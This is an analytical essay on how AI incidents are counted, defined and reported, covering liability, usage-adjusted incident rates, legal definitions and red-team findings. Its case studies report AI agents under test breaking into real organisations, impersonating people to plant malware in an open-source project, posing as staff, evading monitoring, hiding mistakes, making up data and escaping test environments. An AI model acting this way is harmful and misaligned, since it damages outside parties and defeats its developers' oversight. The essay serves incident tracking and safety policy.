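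### What developers can see

A developer can find failures without waiting for press reports by reading complaints, letting users flag bad replies, and running software over production traffic to look for failures that nobody reported. Because the developer knows how many conversations it has checked, it can calculate a failure rate, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

Automated scans still miss a lot because they find only the behaviours that the grader looks for and don't cover what happens after the conversation. A developer may see that its chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy but never learn whether the customer lost money by relying on it. Journalists may hear about the loss without seeing the conversation. A complaint might link the two, but only if the customer realises what went wrong and finds a form that asks about it.

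Companies publish only a small part of what they collect. OpenAI publishes the number of notices it receives under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation measures it takes on its own initiative, and items it reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned and reports it has made to NCMEC. These figures mostly concern people who misuse the systems, so they provide little information about customers who asked an innocent question and got a harmful answer.

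They also depend on how hard the company looks for violations. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined OpenAI's three figures and found that the combined figure grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025. Daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold over the same year, so the combined figure per message fell slightly. The true rate of violations could have fallen further if OpenAI got better at detecting them, or risen if its methods missed new kinds of misuse.

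A policy change can distort moderation counts. In 2024, OpenAI removed a feature called "discoverable links" and deleted the links in bulk. These deletions made up more than 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative that year, and Trout and colleagues had to exclude them.

### Why companies keep quiet

The people best able to explain a failure usually work for the company whose system failed. Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would eventually collect and share incidents too. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) acknowledges that this has not happened as he hoped and attributes much of the companies' reluctance to the law.

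Tort law, including product liability for defective products, lets people sue over harm that others cause them, but they must establish that the harm occurred. Claimants can often obtain a company's internal documents, including its written records of incidents, through legal discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. A frank engineering report on what went wrong and why could become the best evidence against the company that wrote it. In McGregor's view, the companies that best understand a failure therefore have the strongest reason not to document it.

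He thinks the risk is growing and argues that courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and the result could affect around 2,000 similar pending lawsuits. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

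Companies keep records of problems under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in models. McGregor calls these "incident analogues". He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That might make products safer, but it would not add to a public list of incidents.

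McGregor's explanation draws on years of conversations with companies and governments, but he offers no survey or internal documents to show how often legal advice has kept a failure secret. Experience in other industries makes his explanation plausible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that a voluntary scheme won't work if people fear that a report will bring a fine. US aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its reporting scheme. NASA can promise anonymity and offer some protection from liability.

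Liability suppresses some public records but also creates others, because victims who sue put their allegations on file. Trout and colleagues identified 173 lawsuits involving generative AI and related systems from 2023 to 2025 in a database of AI litigation that covers mainly the US. These lawsuits reveal some failures that companies would never have disclosed, but only when a victim has a lawyer and a harm that fits a legal claim.

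By November 2025, China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI. McGregor notes that the EU and Californian rules cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. He expects wider requirements to meet resistance, because people could use government records of harm to sue powerful companies, whereas sharing information about security flaws helps almost everyone. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would seek to define types of AI incident and set a path towards federal reporting.

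### Dividing incidents by usage

Car safety experts can report deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for AI, to see whether incidents were growing faster or slower than usage. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but the method is open enough to check.

They started with four sets of incident figures, each with its own weaknesses:

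| Incident figures | What they count | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, generative AI only | Harms and near harms with public reports | More press attention raises the count; as AI becomes routine, the press covers less of what goes wrong |
| OpenAI's disclosures | User notices, moderation measures, reports to NCMEC | Better detection raises the count; notices may be duplicates |
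| Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts, reports to NCMEC | No figures for bans in 2023, and an estimate for part of 2024 |
| Lawsuits | Suits over generative AI | Filing depends on the legal market; an allegation is not a proven harm |

They measured usage by monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the total number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and companies' spending on access to models. They counted company spending twice because the other four figures mostly reflect consumer use.

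They set each series to 1 in 2023 where data allowed, averaged the series on each side, and divided the incident average by the usage average. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. The ratio was therefore

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196,

a fall of just over 80% in two years. In annual terms, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350%. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use.

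Trout and colleagues then tested whether the result depended on any one source by recalculating it without each series and without each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures. The ratio rose sharply in that version, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023. They are probably right, but the missing data also mean that the only version based entirely on developers' records can't be used to support or contradict the main finding.

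Leaving out one source at a time also cannot detect a problem that affects several sources at once, such as a fall in the share of incidents that people record. If AI systems caused as many incidents per use in 2025 as in 2023, but the share recorded dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio of recorded incidents to use would still have fallen by 80%.

A drop on that scale is conceivable for the public database. Its count of generative AI incidents roughly doubled over the two years, while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold. A small editorial team relying on limited press coverage would have struggled to produce 25 times as many records even if there had been 25 times as many harms. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting far outweighs the effect of greater press attention. The companies' disclosures may instead overcount harms, since they include attempts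 that the company blocked before anyone was harmed.

Usage is also hard to measure. The number of tokens can grow without a matching rise in the number of people relying on AI answers, because newer models that work through a problem at length use far more tokens for each answer, and Google adds AI-written text to its search results. Deepfakes featured in 179 of the 346 incidents that Cybernews counted for 2025, but the number of people chatting to Gemini is a poor measure of how many deepfake scams are in circulation, and the victims have not necessarily used an AI system.

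Trout and colleagues state most of these limits. Three annual figures are too few to establish a statistical trend. The incident index mixes actual harms with failed attempts and allegations that no court has tested. Companies have reason to hide failures in their own use of AI, so nobody knows the true number. There is good evidence that usage grew much faster than recorded incidents, but concluding that AI became safer per use also requires assuming that the share of failures recorded did not fall sharply.

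Even if that assumption holds, harm can grow while the ratio falls. By the index's own figures, recorded incidents nearly quadrupled in two years. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, and Trout and colleagues believe the worst cases are getting worse. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025.

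## Is a red-team finding an incident?

Usually it is not, because most findings harm nobody. Incident counts therefore leave out nearly everything that red teams discover.

A test can harm someone outside it. In 2026, AI agents under test attacked real organisations several times, and the people running the tests had to decide what to call the results and whom to tell.

### The editors' rules

Atherton and McGregor ask editors at the AI Incident Database to check five things before they create a record. There must be a specific event and an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped cause the event, someone must have suffered harm or credible near harm, and at least one source must support the essential facts.

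Most red-team findings don't count as incidents because they fail the harm requirement. Editors usually exclude benchmark failures, model errors that occur only in testing, and security demonstrations that put nobody outside the laboratory at risk. A paper showing that a kind of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack counts as an issue. A deceptive image that researchers generate as a demonstration is usually an issue too, but it is an incident when somebody circulates such an image to defraud investors or mislead voters. Editors can make exceptions if a source documents a real event with a real victim.

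Editors count a chatbot's false or offensive reply as an incident only if there is a consequence, such as a user relying on the reply, a leak of private information or an action that nobody authorised. An invented citation in a lawyer's private draft is normally a product error, but it becomes an incident when the lawyer files the document.

To decide whether AI caused a harm, the editors ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers would call this a but-for test, and it excludes some events that are merely connected with AI. If a company collects employee data for an AI project and poor access controls expose the data, this is not an AI incident, because the same controls would have exposed the data whatever its purpose.

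Near harm is the hardest category to apply to tests. A failed break-in can qualify if it put a real target in danger, but Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm. A tester's attack that is stopped by the chatbot's own filter usually doesn't qualify, because the filter is a built-in safeguard. There may be near harm if an attack reaches a stranger and fails only because the stranger notices something odd.

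As a result, a chatbot whose filters stop a thousand attacks and one that nobody has ever attacked both add nothing to the database. Telling them apart requires the red team's notes.

### What governments count

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or similar legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition covers development, a test that harms an outsider can be an incident. But the harm has to occur, so the OECD would classify a near miss as a hazard, even though the AI Incident Database would list it as an incident.

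The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An event that nearly causes one of these results does not qualify.

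The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. It defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't clearly cover a laboratory test that reaches real companies by mistake. If the definition doesn't cover such a test, a developer whose unreleased model broke into another company's servers might not have to report it under the Act. Laws on hacking and data protection would still apply.

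California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with tests directly. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
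- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No one has to be harmed, but deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

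This exclusion makes sense because, without it, a developer that ran a hundred tests designed to elicit deception might have a hundred reports to file, while a developer that never looked would have none. But the exclusion covers only behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, so it does not apply if a model hides its actions from engineers who are only testing its coding ability. A developer could therefore try to file fewer reports by describing the purpose of its tests more broadly.

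McGregor and colleagues predicted in 2022 that jurisdictions would draw the line between incidents and lesser events in different places. They compared AI with US aviation, where operators must report accidents, which involve deaths, injuries or substantial damage, but usually report lesser incidents voluntarily. They saw an advantage in having a category below incidents for AI. If a country punishes companies for failing to disclose incidents, a company can use this category to report a problem promptly without conceding that it was an incident, and classify it later.

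### Flaw reports

A tester who discovers a weakness needs to tell someone who can fix it, and an incident database is a poor place to do that. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate record, the flaw report. It defines a flaw, roughly, as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone.

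Longpre and colleagues' proposal borrows from software security, where outside researchers report bugs to companies and sometimes earn a "bug bounty". Under the proposal, AI developers would accept flaw reports in a standard form and give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith. There would also be a way to share reports between companies, because an attack that works on one developer's model often works on another's.

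An incident report describes something that happened to particular people at a particular time. A flaw report describes a problem that someone else should be able to reproduce, so it has to include the details needed to fix it. An issue in the AI Incident Database warns the public about a danger, but editors write it from published sources, which may leave those details out.

A single fault can produce all three kinds of record. In the earlier example of a support chatbot that hands over customers' accounts, a tester could file a flaw report. If a newspaper then described the danger, the editors would record an issue. If a thief later used the fault, the editors would record an incident, the only one of the three records that involves a victim.

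Developers have also agreed to share some of this information among themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is limited to risks to national security and public safety, so it would not cover a chatbot that gives bad refund advice. It is unclear how companies use the agreement in practice.

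### One wrong answer

Suppose that a woman with a penicillin allergy asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take amoxicillin. The chatbot tells her that it is safe. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the answer could put her in hospital. The classification of this answer depends on what happens next:

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
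| Only a tester sees the answer | Not an incident; at most an issue | Hazard at most | No |
| The chatbot's own safety check blocks the answer | Usually not near harm | Hazard at most | No |
| The woman reads it and ignores it | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard at most | No |
| She tries to buy the drug, and a pharmacist stops her | Near harm, so an incident | Hazard | No |
| She takes the drug and goes to hospital | Incident | Incident | Yes, if the harm to her health is serious |

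The model may have produced the same words in all five cases. Developers who want to know how often it gives this answer should count all five, while an insurer might care only about the last. None is a critical safety incident under California law, because the chatbot has not deceived its developer or escaped anyone's control.

The but-for test can still rule out the hospital case. If the woman's doctor had already prescribed the drug and she would have taken it whatever the chatbot told her, the chatbot didn't cause her reaction, although its answer was just as wrong.

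If a second patient goes to hospital after the same answer from the same chatbot, editors can record a variant, which is a separate incident involving the same system, with similar causes and harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category because a popular model can repeat a harmful failure thousands of times, too many for editors to write a full record of each. They identify each variant by the original incident's number followed by the variant's own number.

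A variant must itself be an incident, so a red team's repeated successes are not variants, though they resemble them. If a tester gets the same wrong answer 400 times, the team has strong evidence of one flaw, but no incident has occurred.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI had set the agents difficult hacking exercises but had not assigned Hugging Face as the target. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one system and accessed some private information. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* adds that they reached private repositories and credentials.

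Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then investigated. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Few incidents get this much scrutiny, though the investigators still depended on OpenAI for access.

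Under the database's rules this is an incident, because an AI system gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems. It also meets the OECD's definition if the intrusion counts as harm to property, which seems a fair reading. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that researchers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards and that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tests. That helps explain the cause, but the break-in still happened. Hugging Face's staff noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. The but-for test is still met, because this particular break-in would not have occurred without the agents.

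The setting is harder to classify. OpenAI's timeline starts with a training run for an unreleased model and mentions a reward signal. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects such cases on his blog, inferred from this that the agents were still in training, although most accounts describe an evaluation (Willison, 2026). If he is right, this was neither red teaming nor ordinary use. Developers run many tasks during training, and a model can do damage then, before anyone has red-teamed or released it.

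SB 53 gives no clear answer either. No death or injury was reported, so the only category that could plausibly apply is deception of the developer. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, because the exercises measured hacking skill. But officials would still have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI by coordinating on a message board it had not approved, and whether this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

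### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but some of the runs did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that hosted the tests. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In one case, it attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site's scanners removed it about an hour later. Claude obtained a security company's credentials through the package and used them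 to get into the company's systems.

Claude's break-ins at three organisations during testing are incidents too. The editors' rules define an incident by what the system did and who was harmed, so it doesn't matter that Claude had false information about where it was, or whether the victims noticed. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Without Anthropic's review, those two break-ins might never have come to light.

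Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate could make the behaviour look too rare, because most of those runs may have had no way to reach a real organisation. Dividing the six by the number of runs with internet access would give a better rate. The count of six was also incomplete, since ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, which its first scan had missed.

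### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In late July, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute took actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. It identified 19 cases of agents exceeding the limits, 17 of them from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore accounted for nine of the 10 runs, about a fifth of the 43 it took part in.

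In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities and sent misleading messages to the project's volunteers. One person recognised the code as malware and publicly warned the others, and the attempt failed. The institute reported that, as far as it knew, nobody was harmed.

This event fits the database's rule for near harm well, because it had a real target and a believable path to damage, and an alert stranger interrupted it. The OECD would call it a hazard. It could arguably count as actual harm, because another person ran the suspicious code to see what it did, and the agent briefly gained access to that person's isolated test environment. I would not put much weight on this argument, since the person was deliberately investigating the code.

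The institute stressed that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents", since most came from one agent's sustained activity over several days. An editor could reasonably create a single record for the whole episode. The same tests could therefore be reported as 19 cases, 10 runs or one incident.

The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed the episode and found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even after Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real developers. The AI Incident Database would classify the event the same way regardless of this finding, but for a safety team it is worse than Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

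### Epoch AI's website

In October, the safety company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that holds the benchmark's evaluation logs. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that they looked for administrators' credentials and tried more than 200 times to reach the logs.

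Epoch AI noticed the activity and created a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch AI received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this.

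The test differs from the other three because its designers were trying to provoke unauthorised behaviour, so in one sense it worked. But Trajectory Labs acknowledged that it had not asked Epoch AI for permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Neither article reports that the agents got into Epoch AI's live systems. The known harms were lost staff time and unwanted traffic.

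The event of 20 October is a borderline case of near harm. Epoch AI was a real target, and its staff and defences, which were outside the AI system, dealt with the agents. But editors are not supposed to count every blocked probe, and it is unclear how close the agents came to anything valuable. The event is an incident if Epoch AI's records show that an attempt could have succeeded, and an issue otherwise.

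Later rounds of testing show how much consent matters. The two organisations first moved the tests to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents then sent more than 65,000 requests, well above the first day's total, but these are much easier to treat as findings because Epoch AI had accepted the risk. The database's guide has no explicit rule on consent, and tests like these are a good reason to add one.

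SB 53 would probably not require a report of any of this, because the agents' deception was aimed at Epoch AI rather than at Google, and Trajectory Labs had designed the evaluation to elicit unauthorised behaviour.

### Smaller cases

In an earlier case, in May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during tests that Irregular ran, and stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google knew about this by July but did not disclose it until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google argued that the model had caused the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion at once.

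All three cases should count as incidents, though minor ones, because the editors treat actual unauthorised access as enough. They usually don't count a factory robot that shuts itself down before anything happens to anyone, but Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems.

Other cases from 2026 caused less damage, and each of them tests a different part of the rules:

| Case | Outcome | Likely class |
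|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website | The tip went to spam and never reached the police | Arguably near harm, if the tip could have misled detectives |
| Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications on a US State Department website | All were incomplete, and nobody processed them | Probably an issue, since the only known effect was a nuisance |
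| Agents of uncertain origin tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | The attempts apparently failed, and the government saw no sign of a breach | Probably an issue, unless better evidence shows a credible danger |

The Associated Press reported the Philadelphia and Canadian cases, and Willison quotes *The New York Times* on the visa forms. In the Canadian case, the research lab Transluce could not confidently link the agents to OpenAI, although their behaviour matched activity it had attributed to the company. Editors need a source that establishes that an AI system was involved, but they don't need to know the exact model.

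### Tens of thousands of cases under review

In late September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of "incidents". Unnamed sources described these as cases in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or trying to avoid monitoring. They expected that the total could grow much larger.

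Few of these would count as incidents by the editors' definition. The figure combines internal tests, some of them close to red teaming, with real-world events, and it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. In most cases nobody has so far found any real-world harm. Atherton and McGregor caution editors against using scale as a substitute for harm. They are writing about service outages, but the point applies here too. Even ten thousand failed attempts to escape a closed test environment would not count as an incident, though they would be a serious warning about the model.

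The figure is also hard to interpret without a denominator. Mills notes that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If a model misbehaved in 2% of 500,000 runs, there would be 10,000 cases. Anthropic reported a similar rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. However, Anthropic had designed the task so that it could not be solved any other way, so this rate does not describe how the model behaves on normal tasks.

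The story lost details as it spread. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) described tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, behaviour that the companies facilitate for internal safety testing. Mills had reported that some attempts failed and that some cases happened outside testing. A reader of the Mother Jones article could conclude that every attempt succeeded and that every case was a test.

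Part of the confusion comes from the companies' own categories. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had, among other things, covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting such problems. The company now investigates "misalignment", meaning actions that go against human intentions. That category does not require a victim, so it includes many cases that incident editors would leave out. It also omits many they would include, such as a scam in which the AI tool does exactly what the scammer wants. According to ITPro, OpenAI has acknowledged that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment across training, evaluation and deployment.

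OpenAI's criteria for which outsiders to notify first, quoted by thezvi in *What Also Happened*, are much closer to the editors' rules. OpenAI starts with cases in which its models may have bypassed someone else's security controls, may have made an online service less available, or had a negative effect on other people's websites. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties on this basis. That number covers one company and an unfinished review, so it will probably rise, but it is a better starting point for counting incidents than the tens of thousands.

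## Do red teams find the same kinds of failure as ordinary use?

The kinds of failure that red teams find only partly overlap with those found in ordinary use. Red teams mostly look for ways to make a model break its rules. Many of the failures that people report from ordinary use involve a system doing what its user wanted, such as making a fake video for a scammer, or making a mistake that nobody tried to provoke.

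To measure the overlap, someone would have to sort a large set of red-team findings and a large set of incidents into the same categories. One large study comes close, but it used developers' written warnings instead of red-team findings.

### What developers warn about

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied the model cards on Hugging Face, which are pages where developers describe their models and, ideally, the models' risks. In July 2024, the site held 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the blank template in place.

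The researchers had GPT-4o list every risk that the other cards mentioned. It found 37,401 mentions, but removing duplicates left 2,863 risks, because developers often copy the risk section from someone else's card.

Rao and colleagues then sorted three lists into the same categories, mostly with GPT-4o. The lists were the developers' 37,401 mentions, 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A person checked 50 of the developers' risks, and GPT-4o's category matched the person's for 84% of them.

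| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content, and systems that work badly | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False or misleading information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

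Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglect these harms. The evidence for this is much stronger for developers than for researchers. It is fairly weak for researchers because malicious use as a whole accounted for 17% of their risks and 22% of the incidents.

One developer of a text-to-video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces". Deepfake scams, like the one that cheated immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, rely on realistic faces. But the warning doesn't mention fraud, so someone planning tests from it wouldn't know what to try. Rao and colleagues think both groups miss such harms because those harms depend on how other people choose to use a model, which is hard to predict.

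The comparison has some problems. A developer may warn about a risk without testing for it, or test for it and leave it off the card, so the first column is only a rough guide to what red teams find. Copying inflates the most popular warnings, and since each column adds up to 100%, thousands of copied warnings about bias lower the share for fraud. The lists also cover different systems. Most models on Hugging Face process language, while the incidents include crashes by driverless cars, whose makers have little reason to publish a model card there.

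### What goes wrong in public

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined causes more closely, using 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, then labelled the rest separately and settled their disagreements. An incident could have more than one cause. The list below leaves out the five rarest causes, each of which contributed to seven incidents or fewer.

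| What contributed to the incident | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problems with how developers collected or used data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination (false claims that the system presents as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Failure to meet users' expectations, such as replying with gibberish | 36 | 7% |
| Poor-quality training data | 25 | 5% |
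| Use of AI for professional work without a proper check of its output | 23 | 5% |
| Hostile prompts that made the system misbehave | 19 | 4% |
| Failed safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |

Red teams spend much of their time on hostile prompts, which contributed to only 19 of these incidents. This comparison slightly understates the overlap, because red teams also ask models directly for help with scams and fake news, and some of the 198 malicious users presumably made similar requests. But many of those users had no guardrail to get past. In the cases of fake sexual images where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, so testing ChatGPT more thoroughly would not have prevented them.

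Most incidents harmed people or companies that had not used the system, such as the person in a fake video or the company that paid a fraudster. A red-team transcript records only the exchange between the tester and the model. It can show that the model will write a plausible fake message from a chief executive, but not whether an accounts department would believe it.

Hallucination was the most common cause when AI harmed its own users. Red teams can look for hallucinations, but the harm often also depends on a human mistake. Li and colleagues attributed cases where lawyers filed AI-generated falsehoods in court to both the model's invention and the lawyer's failure to check it, and a test of the model would reveal only the invention.

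Their sample has the usual reporting bias, and they warn that the public may hear too much about sensational cases such as deepfakes. They also assumed the worst when a report did not give the outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they labelled the case as though the decision had been wrong.

### Accident or intent?

Malicious use dominates incidents involving generative AI, but not AI incidents in general. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, labelled a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering every kind of AI. In 89 of them, the system had failed in some way, for example by making an error or producing biased results. Most of the harm was unintentional. In another 48 cases, someone had meant to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause harm.

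Li and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents of all kinds. In that analysis, most harm was not malicious and usually affected the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy generative AI makes it to harm strangers.

Some of the unintentional cases would be hard to find by attacking a system. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched staffing to expected customer numbers, which gave workers unpredictable hours at short notice. A red team trying to make the software malfunction could have missed this problem, because it arose when the software worked as intended.

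In another case, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat English tests on behalf of UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The company's reviewers then rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas. A competent test of the software might have caught the absurdly high flag rate, but it would not have shown that the reviewers would go along with so many of the results.

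### Two incident lists that disagree

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 54,386 incidents, more than a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues had. Zhang and colleagues used software to search news archives in English and Chinese, pick out 264,776 reports of specific events, and group the reports that seemed to describe the same event. They then trained a language model on incidents that experts had labelled, and used it to label the rest.

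Rao and colleagues used the same scheme of categories, so their incidents can go beside RiskNet's:

| Category | AI Incident Database (869 incidents) | RiskNet (54,386 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that lack the ability or reliability for the task | About 23% | 19.8% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | 11.8% |
| Breaches of privacy | 7% | 5.9% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 1% | 9.1% |
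| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Almost none | 18.2% |

The lists are roughly similar on unreliable systems, fraud and privacy, but they differ on security and weapons, which are among the dangers red teams take most seriously. Someone relying on the AI Incident Database could conclude that red teams worry about attacks that hardly ever happen, while someone relying on RiskNet could conclude the opposite.

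Part of the gap probably comes from what each collection includes. RiskNet's category covers the use of weapons as well as their development, so news about military AI may account for some of the 18%. About two-thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from one commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, whereas the AI Incident Database draws more heavily on English-language media.

The labels are also unreliable. On test incidents, the model scored 0.58 for the detailed categories, where 1 means no missing or wrong labels. The score fell to 0.37 when rare categories counted as much as common ones. For intent, the model agreed with the experts on 78% of the test incidents, which is too low to show whether accident or malice is more common when the two are close. The software that grouped the reports also tended to split one event into several. It turned 351 known incidents into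 476, and if it did the same throughout, the 54,386 incidents would shrink to about 40,000.

Fraud makes up at least a tenth of both lists, though they differ in language, size and method. The claim that developers underrate fraud therefore doesn't depend on the AI Incident Database alone.

### Do test prompts look like real conversations?

The two records can also be compared by what testers and users type. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

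Kaur measured the similarity of prompts in two ways. The first compared their words, giving more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. The second used a language model to represent the meaning of each sentence, so that two requests for the same thing would score as similar even if they were worded differently. On both measures, a higher score means the prompts are more alike.

| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
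|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark therefore hardly covers the questions people normally ask, so a model could do well on it and still fail often on those questions.

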